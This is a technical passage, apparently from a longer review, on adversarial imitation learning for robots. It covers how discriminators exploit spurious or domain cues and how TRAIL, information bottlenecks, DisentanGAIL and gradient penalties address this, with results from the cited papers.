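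Konstantinidis and colleagues encountered a form of the saturation problem. Their policy has to vary its actions widely to explore, and the discriminator could recognise it by that variation alone. They added random noise to the expert's actions, with the same standard deviation as the policy's, which smoothed the decision boundary. This noise adapts during training, as the bottleneck does, but it removes one known difference between expert and agent, while the bottleneck limits information in general.

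After ten simulated seconds, 0.65% of their AIRL vehicles had collided, compared with 10.61% of those trained by behavioural cloning. Position errors were much closer, at 13.6 metres for AIRL and 14.4 metres for behavioural cloning. They reused the trained driving policy but not its reward, so these results support AIRL as a way to imitate drivers but don't test whether the learned reward transfers in driving.

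## Robot arms learning from camera images with irrelevant cues

An information limit restricts how much a discriminator can retain about its input, but training determines which details it retains, and with camera images these can be irrelevant to the task. In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) trained a discriminator on images of a robot arm lifting a red block, and it learned to recognise the expert's recordings by the positions of other blocks. Those positions are a spurious feature because they separate the expert's data from the agent's but are unrelated to the task.

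TRAIL limits which information the discriminator can use. It trains the discriminator to be unable to tell expert from agent on frames where the two should look alike, such as the first frames of each episode. Researchers at DeepMind developed the method and presented a revised version of the work at the Conference on Robot Learning in 2020. TRAIL solved a task that ordinary GAIL failed. An information bottleneck might well have failed it too, although nobody seems to have tested this.

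### How a good agent spoils its own reward

Early in training the arm rarely lifts anything, so a raised red block reliably distinguishes the expert from the agent. The agent receives more reward as its behaviour gets closer to a lift. As it improves, this difference shrinks, but the discriminator is still trained to tell the two apart by any available feature. It then relies on features that the agent can't control, and a perfect lift may receive almost no reward because the green block started in a position that isn't in the expert's demonstrations.

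Żołna and colleagues describe a failure that comes late in training, because the agent has become good at the task. Saturation usually comes earlier. *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (2025), a survey, describes discriminators becoming overconfident especially early in training, when the agent's movements are far from the recordings.

Some spurious features come from memorisation. A set of 100 demonstrations contains only 100 starting arrangements of the blocks, and a flexible network can memorise them all. Fresh demonstrations would expose this because they would contain new arrangements. Other spurious features are systematic, such as a background that differs slightly from the agent's in every demonstration. A discriminator that uses the background would classify all fresh demonstrations correctly and still give the agent a useless reward.

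### Training the discriminator to fail on chosen frames

TRAIL needs two constraining sets, one of expert frames and one of agent frames, which should contain no sign of who is better at the task. The simplest choice is the first 10 frames of every episode, before the arm has done much. Another is to run a random policy in both the expert's set-up and the agent's. The discriminator should be unable to tell the two sets apart, so TRAIL reverses its loss on them:

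```
loss = average of −log D(s)          over the expert's frames
     + average of −log(1 − D(s))     over the agent's frames
     − λ · (the same two averages over the constraining sets)
```

The last line applies only while the discriminator's accuracy on the constraining sets is at least one half. Suppose a batch contains 10 expert and 10 agent frames from these sets, and the discriminator classifies 17 of the 20 correctly. The reversed loss then pushes it towards mistakes until it gets fewer than 10 right, at which point the last line no longer applies. Without this condition, the discriminator could lower its total loss indefinitely by being confidently wrong about the constraining frames.

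Żołna and colleagues set λ to 1, which is a stronger constraint than it looks. The first two lines still reward the discriminator for separating early frames, but in a 200-step episode the first 10 frames are only 5% of the data. Those frames make up the entire constraining batch, so the pressure against separating them is about 20 times as strong as the reward for doing so.

A constraint on early frames can affect the rest of the episode because the distractor blocks stay in view. A network that recognises the expert by the green block's position will do so in the first frame too, and the reversed loss discourages that. The loss doesn't completely prevent the discriminator from using this cue, because it could use the green block's position only in frames where the arm has already moved and still satisfy the constraint on early frames.

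Żołna and colleagues claim that a constraining set always helps if it captures some of the irrelevant features, even if it misses others. Their tests show that the set still needs to be chosen with some care. Using 1 to 20 early frames worked well on two tasks, but performance gradually declined beyond 20. Later frames are more likely to show the arm doing something useful, and the constraint then prevents the discriminator from using that behavior.

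### Stopping episodes before the agent succeeds for long

The same researchers also tried to prevent the late failure directly, by keeping successful behaviour out of the agent's data. Their early-stopping rule restarts a training episode when the discriminator's score has been above the episode's median so far for 10 steps in a row, which suggests that the agent is doing something expert-like. Ending the episode there leaves few frames of a raised block in the agent's data. The expert's demonstrations usually end with a raised block, so the discriminator can still use it to recognise the expert.

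One study compared three stopping rules for GAIL on a simulated Jaco arm, which had to lift a red cube, put it in a box, or stack it on a blue cube. Stopping on the true task reward worked best, but in practice an imitator doesn't have that reward. An adaptive rule reached human performance on all three tasks. Stopping after a fixed number of steps could also work very well, but the right number differed between tasks.

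TRAIL combines the adaptive rule with the constraining sets. GAIL with early stopping is therefore the fairest comparison, since it lacks only the sets.

### The distractor task

The experiments used simulated Jaco and Sawyer arms. For each task, people controlled the arm by hand to record 100 demonstrations. The discriminator received camera images but not actions. Each evaluation episode lasted 200 steps and scored one point for every step in which the task was complete. None of the GAIL-based methods trained on these points.

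When a Sawyer arm had to lift a red block on an otherwise empty table, all methods did reasonably well. Żołna and colleagues then added a blue and a green block, which the arm could ignore. Behavioural cloning scored about the same, but the extra blocks hurt every version of GAIL. TRAIL scored higher than the human demonstrators.

A control experiment tested whether memorised block positions caused the failure. In the "seeded" version, the agent's training episodes started from block arrangements taken from the demonstrations, so the arrangements could no longer distinguish the expert from the agent. The final evaluation still used other arrangements. GAIL with early stopping did much better in this version. Because the extra blocks were still on the table, their presence alone can't explain the original failure.

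The discriminators' scores on 25 held-out demonstrations support the same explanation. GAIL's discriminator, with early stopping, scored the training demonstrations close to 1 but the held-out ones below 0.5, so it classified new expert behaviour as the agent's. TRAIL's discriminator scored both sets similarly throughout training. This is also evidence that it did not exploit the loophole in later frames, at least not by memorising individual demonstrations.

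In the hardest version of the task, the robot arm in the demonstrations also looked different from the one being trained, which gave the discriminator a systematic cue as well as the memorised ones. GAIL made no real progress, while TRAIL eventually beat behavioural cloning. TRAIL performed about as well whether its constraining sets came from early frames or random behaviour.

### TRAIL also needed data augmentation

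The constraining sets alone were not enough. Żołna and colleagues also randomly altered the discriminator's images by changing brightness, contrast and colour, cropping and rotating them, adding noise, and sometimes hiding one camera's view. The table gives the approximate best score in the first 12 hours of training, averaged over runs.

| Task | Method | With augmentation | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
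| Red block alone | GAIL, early stopping | 165 | 115 |
| Red block alone | TRAIL | 155 | 165 |
| With distractors | GAIL, early stopping | 30 | 5 |
| With distractors | TRAIL | 180 | 10 |

A score of 180 means that the block was up for 90% of the episode. Without augmentation, TRAIL scored only 10 on the distractor task, possibly because the constraining sets contain just 1,000 expert frames, 10 from each demonstration. A large network could memorise those frames as exceptions and use the distractors everywhere else. Augmentation changes the images randomly, which makes the frames harder to memorise.

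Without distractors, the constraining sets gave no advantage once both methods had augmentation. Their benefit appeared only when there was something irrelevant to exploit.

### Rewards from a perfectly saturated discriminator

Żołna and colleagues also replaced the learned discriminator with an "oracle" that always gave 1 to expert frames and 0 to agent frames. These are the rewards a discriminator would give if a spurious feature separated the two perfectly. With the red block alone, the agent reached about half of TRAIL's final score. With distractors, it averaged less than 5 points.

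All the agent's own behaviour earned zero reward, so it probably learned from the demonstrations, which were stored in the replay memory alongside its own experience. The reinforcement-learning algorithm uses this memory to train a second network, the critic, to predict future reward. From the demonstrations, the critic could learn that certain situations lead to reward, and the policy could learn to reach them. The algorithm in the appendix stores the demonstrations with their actions, although the paper's conclusion describes TRAIL as working without expert actions.

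*SQIL* (2019) uses such constant rewards on purpose. It gives 1 for the demonstrated action in a demonstrated state and 0 for everything else, which encourages the agent to return to familiar situations after a mistake. Its experiments suggest that this can work as well as more complex methods with learned rewards. So an agent can sometimes learn even if it gets the same reward for everything it does. VAIL's policies couldn't learn this way, because PPO trained them only on their own attempts.

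The oracle still did far worse than TRAIL on both tasks, so the learned reward mattered. The oracle's performance collapsed with distractors, perhaps because the critic had the same weakness as GAIL's discriminator and predicted high rewards only for block arrangements it had seen in the demonstrations.

### A spurious cue costs at most one bit

Peng and colleagues wrote that a compressed representation can improve generalisation by ignoring distractors in the input. This is true only of details that don't help the classifier predict its label. A discriminator's label is "expert" or "agent", and the position of the green block predicts it very well. The block is irrelevant to lifting, but the bottleneck can't detect that.

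Żołna and colleagues make a similar objection to what they call unstructured regularisation, which they say includes the variational discriminator bottleneck. They argue that it can't stop a discriminator from using features that differ systematically between expert and agent. They add that the discriminator must read block positions from the image to judge a lift, so a general restriction can't simply remove this ability.

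Counting the bits needed for the cue makes the objection more precise. The classifier only needs to know whether the arrangement on the table is one of 100 memorised ones, which takes at most 1 bit when there are equal numbers of expert and agent frames. Identifying which of the 100 it is would take 6.6 bits. The encoder can do the whole comparison before it adds noise, and the information limit doesn't restrict how complicated that comparison is.

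As the agent improves, a task feature gives less information about the source for each bit the code uses on it. Suppose the feature is whether the red block is raised, and it identifies the source correctly with probability p, with errors equally likely in both directions. Each bit the code uses on this feature then gives at most (2p − 1)² bits about the source, by a standard result in information theory. A spurious cue that identifies the source perfectly can give a full bit for each bit used. The figures in this table come from that formula, not from either paper.

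| Accuracy of the task feature | Bits it carries about the source | Most gained per bit spent |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

At the start of training, the task feature may be as good a use of the information limit as the distractors. Once the agent succeeds often enough to lower the task feature's accuracy to 75%, the distractors are at least four times as useful for the same share of the limit.

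The limit of 0.5 nats from the humanoid experiments would not change this preference. In the earlier Gaussian example, a code that already uses 0.5 nats on a perfect cue still gains about 0.75 nats for each further nat it uses on that cue. It would gain at most 0.25 nats for each nat used on the task feature, and less once it carries most of the answer. The best discriminator under the limit therefore leaves out the task feature. Without a limit, the discriminator could keep that feature without penalty, so a bottleneck could even make the reward worse.

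*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) models learning as a search for the shortest combined description of a classifier and its data. The theory predicts that classifiers begin with simple spurious shortcuts and adopt complex features only when there is enough data to justify them. By this measure, a list of 100 block arrangements adds a lot to the description because the classifier has to store it, while a shortcut based on a different-looking arm adds little. An information bottleneck treats the two cues alike, because either can reach the classifier as a single bit. Marty and colleagues tested ordinary classifiers on a partly synthetic benchmark, so their results don't show in what order a discriminator would learn these cues.

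### What a bottleneck could still do

A limit below one bit keeps the discriminator from being certain, whatever cue it uses. This can let a task feature that is still in the code affect the reward more. Suppose the distractors contribute −9 to the log-odds of every agent frame and a raised block adds 1. The raised block then increases GAIL's reward by only 0.0002. If the limit weakens the distractors' contribution to −2, the raised block increases the reward by 0.19, nearly 900 times as much.

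This defence fails if the code carries only the spurious cue. Every agent frame then gets a reward of 0.13 whether or not the arm lifts the block, as with the earlier two-point code, and the reward is no more informative than the oracle's.

Żołna and colleagues' own results suggest that their objection is too strong for memorised cues. One of their comparison methods, proposed by Reed and colleagues in 2018, passes the images through a network with fixed random weights, and only a very small network on top learns to separate expert from agent. The random weights don't favour the task over the distractors, yet this version of GAIL did reasonably well on the distractor task. With early stopping added, it was the only method besides TRAIL to beat behavioural cloning. Żołna and colleagues explain that random features make spurious associations harder to find. TRAIL still scored clearly higher,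 and the random-feature version remained prone to overfitting.

Random features restrict what the discriminator can compute, whereas an information bottleneck lets the encoder compute anything and restricts only what it passes on. The success of random features therefore suggests that other restrictions on the discriminator may help, but it doesn't show that a bottleneck would stop memorisation.

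The team also tested spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer of a network can amplify changes in its input. It did slightly better than plain GAIL but still failed with distractors. They cite Peng and colleagues' bottleneck as related work but report no experiment with it, so the prediction that it would fail on this task is untested.

VAIL's success with video doesn't settle the question either, because the computer-rendered scenes probably contained few spurious cues. VAIL's saliency maps highlighted the character, but the scenes had no strong distractor to test the discriminator.

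No published experiment seems to have trained a variational discriminator bottleneck on data with a deliberately planted spurious cue. The distractor task would suit such an experiment, using several information limits and the same held-out demonstrations. Another useful check is to change one thing at a time, as Sohm and colleagues did with their Klask discriminator. The feature they found, closeness to the ball, was already part of the expert policy's own reward. For the robot arm, moving only the green block would show whether the reward depends on that block.

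In a further test, described in an early version of the TRAIL paper, the researchers trained a small extra classifier on the discriminator's image features to predict which of two random halves each demonstration belonged to. Because the split is random, the classifier can succeed only if the features identify individual demonstrations. Applying this test to a bottleneck's noisy code could show whether a tighter limit on information removes memorised details, but the test would miss a code that records only whether an image came from the expert or the agent.

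### Later attempts to choose the relevant features

TRAIL requires someone to know where expert and agent should look alike. In *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023) tried to find irrelevant features without constraining sets. They assume that a relevant feature has the same relation to expertise in different settings, while a spurious one may not. They penalize the discriminator when multiplying its output by a slightly different number would lower its loss in a setting, because it is then relying on a relation that isn't quite right for that setting. This method needs data from several settings, such as different experts or older versions of the policy.

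Their table of results doesn't support the consistent benefit they report on a simple navigation task. The table covers four penalty strengths, each tested with four different numbers of discriminator updates, for both GAIL and AIRL. The penalty raised the average return in 16 of these 32 cases and lowered it in the other 16.

The results on simulated walking robots are more favourable. With GAIL and the reinforcement-learning algorithm SAC, the penalty gave the highest average return on all four robots. On a four-legged robot, it raised the return from 2,163 to 4,291, compared with 3,292 for a gradient penalty. However, returns varied widely between runs. The researchers also planted no known spurious feature, so the penalty may have helped for a reason unrelated to spurious features. They did not compare the penalty with an information bottleneck.

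Researchers can also remove irrelevant information before it reaches the discriminator. In their main experiments on robot policies, Zhu and Wang gave the discriminator only the robot's joint positions from a single moment, which kept it from using the background or the appearance of other objects. But this can also hide relevant information, because joint positions alone don't show whether the robot has picked anything up.

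*Learning from Observation* (2025), a survey of imitation without expert actions, describes newer discriminators that score separate patches of an image or use diffusion models, the kind of network used in many image generators. The survey presents both as ways to make the reward more informative. Neither method directly specifies which parts of an image matter, so the discriminator could still identify the expert from a patch containing a distractor.

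The policy can also learn to attend to the wrong object. *CIVIL* (2025) addresses this by having human teachers add information to their demonstrations about why they acted, instead of leaving the robot to infer which objects matter. A teacher could give a discriminator similar help, much as TRAIL's designer does by choosing the constraining sets.

*What Matters, When?* (2026) reports that policies trained on camera images fail when other objects look similar to the relevant one, and that the relevant object changes during a task. When a robot stacks a red block on a blue one, for example, the red block matters for the grasp and the blue one for the placement. The researchers tested training with added distractors and guiding the policy's attention differently in each phase. TRAIL's constraint stays the same throughout a task, so a discriminator for longer tasks might need different constraining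 sets for different phases.

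## Imitating an expert with a different body or appearance

TRAIL's hardest test used demonstrations from a robot arm that looked different from the agent's. The difference is larger when a robot learns from videos of a person or of a robot with more joints. Every frame then shows which body is acting, so a discriminator can separate expert from agent without using anything about the task.

Cetin and Celiktutan (2021) designed DisentanGAIL for this problem in *Domain-Robust Visual Imitation Learning with Mutual Information Constraints*. DisentanGAIL limits the information in the discriminator's code about where an image came from, whereas the variational discriminator bottleneck (VDB) limits information about the whole image. In simulation, it often came close to the expert's performance on tasks where an unrestricted discriminator did poorly. But its limit on the demonstrations is very loose,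 and the network that measures the information can underestimate it.

### Hiding the domain from the classifier

A domain consists of a body, its surroundings and the camera's view of them. Each image's domain label is 1 if the image comes from the expert's domain and 0 if it comes from the agent's.

Stadie, Abbeel and Sutskever (2017) had already tried to remove this label from a discriminator's features in *Third-Person Imitation Learning*. Their discriminator has a feature extractor and two classifiers, one that judges whether the behaviour is the expert's and one that predicts the domain. Backpropagation flips the sign of the domain classifier's gradient before it reaches the extractor. This produces what researchers call domain confusion, in which the domain classifier learns to recognise the domain while the extractor learns features that make this harder.

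Stadie and colleagues also recorded failed attempts in the expert's domain, so the discriminator can't identify expert behaviour from the surroundings alone.

Stadie and colleagues tested the method on a moving point, a two-joint reaching arm and a pendulum. The camera angle differed by about 40 degrees in the first two tasks, and the pendulum's colour differed in the third. Domain confusion was essential for good performance on all three. Its fixed weight had to be chosen carefully, because a low weight left domain information in the features and a high one destroyed information that the reward needed. The method failed when the camera angle was changed for the pendulum, which they attributed to features with too little information left.

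### Why a limit of zero is too strict

Stadie and colleagues aim for zero mutual information between the features and the domain label. Cetin and Celiktutan argue that fully enforcing this could prevent all learning, but add that a penalty with a fixed weight enforces it only loosely.

Each observation in their toy example consists of two binary digits. The first gives the domain, and the second is 1 at the target and 0 elsewhere. The data are two expert runs and two agent runs, with three observations each. The target appears in four of the expert's six observations but only one of the agent's, so the second digit carries about 0.2 bits of information about the domain. If the limit on information about the domain is zero, a deterministic code has to discard this digit, which is the only sign of success.

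Every demonstration comes from the expert's domain and every attempt from the agent's, so the domain label is also the label the classifier has to predict. If a code contains no information about the domain, a classifier that reads one code at a time can only output 0.5 for every code.

The example leaves out the failed attempts that Stadie and colleagues used, which weaken the objection. Suppose we add six runs from the expert's domain that miss the target. The target then appears in 4 of the 24 observations from that domain, or one in six, the same proportion as in the agent's domain. A code could then record whether the target was reached without revealing anything about the domain. But the proportions would match only until the agent improved.

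### The two limits in DisentanGAIL

DisentanGAIL's encoder turns each image into a noisy Gaussian code, and its classifier takes the codes of the four most recent images as input. Two constraints limit the mutual information between a single code and the domain label.

The first constraint applies to the expert's demonstrations and the agent's attempts, and keeps the information about the domain below 1 bit. Cetin and Celiktutan reason that the classifier then can't rely on the domain alone, so it has to use signs of progress towards the goal.

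The second limit applies to "prior data", recorded in both domains while neither side attempts the task. In the experiments, both sides acted at random. Progress towards the goal should be about the same in the two sets, so any difference between them probably comes from the domain, and the limit is set close to zero. The idea resembles TRAIL's constraining sets.

The first limit is weak. Cetin and Celiktutan set it to 0.99 bits, and by Fano's inequality a code with that much information can still identify the domain 99.9% of the time. The limit also applies equally to a change of colour and a sign of success if they help to separate expert from agent. Only the second limit specifically targets domain information.

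The units may also be mixed up in the same way as in Peng and colleagues' threshold. If the formula uses natural logarithms, the limit is 0.99 nats, which is more than a binary label can carry, so the limit would bind only because of errors in the estimate.

The second limit covers only what random behaviour shows. A robot acting at random may never lift an object, for example, so the limit does little to remove information about domain differences that appear only during a lift. The limit also removes some information about success if one body reaches the target by chance more often than the other.

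### Estimating the information with a network

DisentanGAIL estimates the mutual information with the method that Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation* (MINE). A small "statistics network" T receives a code and a domain label and outputs a number. Its training maximises the right-hand side of

```
I(Z; d) ≥ average of T(z, d) over real pairs
          − log( average of exp(T(z, d)) over shuffled pairs )
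```

Shuffling the labels within a batch breaks any link between code and label. The network raises the estimate by giving high values to real pairs and low values to pairs that occur only after shuffling.

Suppose the code always reveals the domain and the two domains are equally common, so the true mutual information is 0.693 nats. If T outputs 1 when code and label match and −1 when they don't, the real pairs average 1. Half of the shuffled pairs match, so the second term is log((e + 1/e)/2), or 0.43, and the estimate is 0.57 nats. The best possible T would give 0.693. A network that outputs the same number for every pair gives an estimate of zero, even though the code always reveals the domain.

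The estimate is therefore a lower bound on the mutual information, but only when the averages are exact. With small batches it can be too high. Belghazi and colleagues found that the gradient is also biased, and they reduced this bias with a moving average. *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (Song and Ermon, 2019) showed that the estimate's variance can grow exponentially with the true mutual information. This matters less here because a domain label carries at most 1 bit.

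A bigger concern is that MINE gives a lower bound on the information, while the VDB's KL term is an upper bound. If the KL term stays under the limit, the information does too. A low MINE estimate, however, could mean that the code holds little domain information or that the statistics network failed to detect it. Domain confusion has the same weakness, since another classifier might be able to identify the domain when the trained one can't.

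The KL term is not an easy replacement, however, because it covers all the information in the code. Holding it at 0.001 would remove nearly everything about the task as well. Applying the same bound to the domain label alone would require computing the density of codes over a whole domain, which is as hard as computing p(z) for the ordinary bottleneck.

### How the penalties adapt

Each limit has its own penalty, with a weight that changes after every episode. For the demonstrations, the penalty is β times the estimated information, and the weight follows a simple rule:

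```
β ← 1.5 · β     if the estimate is above the limit
β ← β / 1.5     if the estimate is below half the limit
```

Ten updates in the same direction change β by a factor of about 58. When the information is between half the limit and the full limit, β stays the same, but the penalty still pushes the information down. This may explain how such a loose limit can have an effect.

For the prior data, the penalty is λ · (estimate − 0.001), and λ follows the same kind of update as the VDB's penalty weight. Cetin and Celiktutan found that this version enforces a limit more precisely but takes longer to settle.

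### Domain information disguising

The encoder is trained to lower a statistics network's estimate of the domain information in its output. If the statistics network gets stuck in a poor solution, the encoder can lower the estimate without removing that information, by storing it in a form the network doesn't detect. Cetin and Celiktutan call this domain information disguising.

The first countermeasure is to train two statistics networks independently and use the higher estimate. The penalty's gradient passes through only one of them at a time, so the encoder can't easily learn to evade both, and a network that is stuck has a chance to recover. The higher estimate is still only a lower bound, however. The second countermeasure is spectral normalisation, which makes it harder for the classifier to use small differences between codes that the statistics networks missed.

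When the expert differed from the learner in both body and appearance, removing both countermeasures lowered the score on a reaching task from 0.860 to 0.763, where random behaviour scores 0 and the expert scores 1. Removing only one made almost no difference on this task. On a pendulum task, the score fell from 0.918 to 0.864 without spectral normalisation, to 0.789 with a single statistics network, and to 0.750 with both changes. The pendulum results varied a lot between runs.

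### What the limits leave open

Both limits apply to single frames, but the classifier receives four. A difference in colour is visible in every frame, and each code gets fresh noise, so combining the codes averages out some of the noise. If one code identifies the domain 89% of the time, which takes about 0.5 bits, a majority vote over four codes, with ties broken at random, is right about 97% of the time.

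Patterns across frames can reveal even more about the domain. Suppose a digit in the code is 1 half the time in both domains, but changes slowly in one and quickly in the other. You can't infer the domain from that digit in a single code, but you often can from four consecutive codes. Useful information can get through the same way, because the limits don't count the direction of a movement if it shows only across frames.

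As in VAIL, the policy's reward uses the mean code, without noise, so it can identify the domain with certainty even if sampled codes carry only 0.01 bits about it. The two domains' mean codes would then be close together, so spectral normalisation limits how much the classifier's output can differ between them.

Some leaked domain information may do no direct harm. DisentanGAIL's reward is the discriminator's log-odds, log D − log(1 − D). If the domain shifts the log-odds of every agent image by the same amount, every reward shifts equally. Because all episodes have the same length, this doesn't change which behaviour is best. The leak does harm while the discriminator is being trained, because a discriminator that can already separate the images by domain gains little from learning about the task.

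### Results on six families of tasks

Cetin and Celiktutan used six families of simulated tasks. Tasks in the same family shared a goal but could differ in body, appearance or both. In the reaching family, for example, the arm had two or three links and the camera could be tilted by 14 degrees. They ran each experiment five times.

The table gives the scores when the expert differs from the learner in both body and appearance. The version without prior data has only the first limit. The "Domain confusion" version uses the loss from Stadie and colleagues in DisentanGAIL's own discriminator, and "Stadie's original" is their earlier system.

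| Method | Reacher | Pendulum | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Pusher | Striker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisentanGAIL | 0.860 | 0.918 | 0.749 | 0.712 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Without prior data | 0.578 | 0.887 | 0.622 | 0.660 | 0.677 | 0.707 |
| Domain confusion | 0.523 | 0.786 | 0.619 | 0.486 | 0.747 | 0.554 |
| No regularisation | 0.186 | 0.682 | 0.543 | 0.247 | 0.657 | 0.504 |
| Stadie's original | 0.235 | 0.254 | 0.362 | 0.066 | −0.020 | 0.081 |

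The full method had the highest average in every family. It only slightly outscored the version without prior data on the pendulum. On Half-Cheetah, a two-legged running task, that version scored 0.660, with a standard error of 0.231.

The original system is a weak baseline because it used a less data-efficient reinforcement-learning algorithm. It reached 0.626 on Reacher with five times as much experience. The domain-confusion method is a fairer comparison because it uses the same model and learning algorithm as DisentanGAIL.

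Cetin and Celiktutan also gave the prior data to the classifier as extra examples of non-expert behaviour. Some of these images come from the expert's domain, so they make the classifier less likely to use that domain as proof of expertise. The failed attempts Stadie used have a similar effect. The drop from 0.860 to 0.578 on Reacher therefore reflects the loss of both the second limit and these extra examples.

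The version without prior data and the version without regularisation both lack the extra examples, so comparing them comes closest to testing the first limit alone. That limit raised the score by about 0.4 on Reacher and Half-Cheetah, by 0.2 on the pendulum and Striker, and by less than 0.1 on Hopper and Pusher.

The experiments did not include a VDB. The unregularised version has a noisy code but no KL penalty, so its low scores don't show how an ordinary information bottleneck would perform.

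To see what the codes contained, Cetin and Celiktutan matched images across the two domains by finding the closest codes. On Reacher, the matched images showed the arm's tip in similar places even when the links pointed in different directions. On Pusher and Striker, they showed the object and the hand in similar positions. Domain confusion gave less consistent matches on the harder tasks.

### Tighter limits on the demonstrations

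Cetin and Celiktutan also tightened the first limit on the two simpler families. This table shows their scores with both kinds of difference. The accuracy ceiling is calculated from Fano's inequality with the limits taken as bits, and it applies to a single code.

| Limit | Accuracy ceiling | Reacher | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99.9% | 0.860 | 0.918 |
| 0.75 | 95.8% | 0.897 | 0.772 |
| 0.50 | 89.0% | 0.837 | 0.790 |
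| 0.25 | 78.5% | 0.848 | 0.720 |
| 0.01 | 55.9% | 0.576 | 0.630 |

On Reacher, any limit from 0.25 to 0.99 worked about equally well, and only 0.01 was clearly too tight. Pendulum scores were highest with the loosest limit, but their standard errors are between 0.1 and 0.35. Cetin and Celiktutan conclude that tighter limits generally hurt performance, especially when the bodies differ. Again using MINE, they estimated that codes under tighter limits carried less information about the true reward.

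The agent still learned at the tightest limit, 0.01, scoring 0.921 on Reacher and 0.992 on the pendulum when the domains did not differ. The problem shown by the toy example at zero information may not occur in the full system, which has random codes, four frames of input and extra examples from the expert's domain. The true information may also have been higher than the estimate.

### Later methods for imitation from video

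Choi, Chae and colleagues (2023) tested DisentanGAIL on harder tasks in *Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning with Visual Observation*. Pendulum episodes lasted 1,000 steps instead of 50, and the reaching target could be in any of 16 places instead of one. DisentanGAIL did well on the short tasks with a fixed target but poorly on the harder versions.

On two reaching tasks where the number of links changed, the older methods improved at first and then gradually got worse. The original DisentanGAIL scores would not show such a decline, because each score is the best performance so far in that run.

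Choi and colleagues also plotted DisentanGAIL's codes in two dimensions. The codes for images of random behaviour in the agent's domain lay well apart from those for the expert's images, even though some random actions should resemble expert ones. Choi and colleagues take this gap as a sign that the codes still contained domain information. The gap is suggestive, but a discriminator should also separate expert behaviour from random behaviour, and such plots can distort distances.

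D3IL gives each image one code for its domain and another for its behaviour. Combining the behaviour code from one domain with the domain code from the other should produce a realistic image, and encoding that image should return the same two codes. A behaviour code that lacks necessary information, or still contains the domain, tends to fail these checks. On a transfer task from a three-link arm to a two-link one, the checks and related terms raised the return from −10.7 to −2.6.

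D3IL still trains its encoders against domain classifiers but sets no numerical limit on the information. It then freezes the encoders and trains a separate discriminator, with a gradient penalty, to supply the reward. Freezing prevents the encoders from learning new ways to hide the domain while the policy trains, but also from adapting to behaviour that appears only later. D3IL outperformed DisentanGAIL by a wide margin on most of the harder tasks, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the information limits because the two methods differ in many other ways.

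Other researchers have focused on how to learn the code. *Adversarial Imitation Learning from Visual Observations using Latent Information* (Giammarino, Queeney and Paschalidis, 2023) runs the discriminator on a code learned from sequences of images. *Visually Robust Adversarial Imitation Learning from Videos with Contrastive Learning* (2024) trains the code to be similar for images that differ only in appearance. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2025) first converts the video into a form modelled on event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of full pictures. It reports that learning a code directly from the original images worked poorly when the two domains looked different.

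## The bottleneck compared with noise and gradient penalties

Noise, gradient penalties and information bottlenecks can all make a discriminator's output change more gradually with its input. Small input noise has almost the same effect as one kind of gradient penalty. The variational discriminator bottleneck (VDB) also adds noise, but training determines how much each feature receives.

The VDB combined with a gradient penalty gave the best results on one set of images but made little difference on another. A later comparison of seven regularisers, or methods of restraining a network during training, did not include the VDB. The VDB's first author used a gradient penalty in a later system.

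### Small noise acts like a gradient penalty

In *Stabilizing Training of Generative Adversarial Networks through Regularization* (2017), Roth, Nowozin and colleagues derived a gradient penalty from instance noise to get the effect of the noise without sampling it. Sampling noise for every pixel adds randomness to training, which takes many samples to average out.

Suppose we add Gaussian noise ξ with variance γ to every number in the input x. For small γ, the average of a smooth function f over the noise is

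```
average of f(x + ξ)  =  f(x)  +  (γ/2) · Δf(x)  +  terms of order γ²
```

Here Δf is the sum of f's second derivatives, one for each input number. For example, if f(x) = x², the second derivative is 2 and the noise adds γ to the average.

We can apply this to GAIL's loss. If t is the discriminator's log-odds, the chain rule gives

```
expert's data:   Δ(−log D)        =  D(1 − D)·‖∇t‖²  −  (1 − D)·Δt
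agent's data:    Δ(−log(1 − D))   =  D(1 − D)·‖∇t‖²  +  D·Δt
```

where ∇t is the slope of the log-odds with respect to the input. The best possible discriminator satisfies p_E·(1 − D) = p_A·D at every input, so the Δt terms cancel when we add the two averages. Only the squared slopes remain. Roth and colleagues write the result as

```
loss with noise  ≈  loss without noise
   + (γ/2) · [ average of (1 − D)²·‖∇t‖²   over the expert's data
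             + average of D²·‖∇t‖²         over the agent's data ]
```

At the best discriminator, these weights give the same total as D(1 − D). The derivation holds for small noise near that discriminator, and Roth and colleagues say that using the result as a general penalty is heuristic.

When the discriminator saturates, it confidently rejects agent states, and this penalty barely affects those states because their weights are so small. An agent state's weight falls from 0.25 at D = 0.5 to 0.00000001 at D = 0.0001.

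Small noise has the same weakness. In the earlier example, with Gaussians centred on +4 and −4, noise with a spread of 1 was too weak to give the agent a usable reward. A spread of 4 was enough, but the expansion doesn't cover noise that large. Noise and this penalty are therefore interchangeable only at noise levels that may be too low to help when the expert and agent are far apart.

### How the bottleneck chooses the noise

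The VDB's noise can be translated into an equivalent amount of input noise. Suppose the expert's input is +a, the agent's is −a, and the encoder multiplies the input by a constant c before adding noise with a spread of 1. This is the same as adding noise with a spread of 1/c to the input and then multiplying by c. If the encoder uses the whole information limit I_c, the equivalent input noise is

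```
spread = a / √(2·I_c)
```

With a limit of 0.5 nats, the spread of the noise equals a, so it is 4 when the two inputs are at +4 and −4, and 1 when they are at +1 and −1. The noise therefore shrinks without a schedule as the agent approaches the expert.

Roth and colleagues reduced their penalty's weight, γ, on a schedule. By default, it fell from 2.0 to 0.02 over training, regardless of how well the generator was doing. The VDB replaces this schedule with a single information limit, which the user still has to choose.

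The encoder also determines which features the noise obscures. Suppose the angle of a leg separates expert from agent but the colour of the floor does not. The encoder can discard the floor's colour, which has the same effect as hiding it under unlimited noise, and use all the information the bottleneck allows to encode the leg's angle. Instance noise, by contrast, blurs both features. But if the floor's colour separated expert from agent better than the leg's angle did, the encoder would keep the colour instead.

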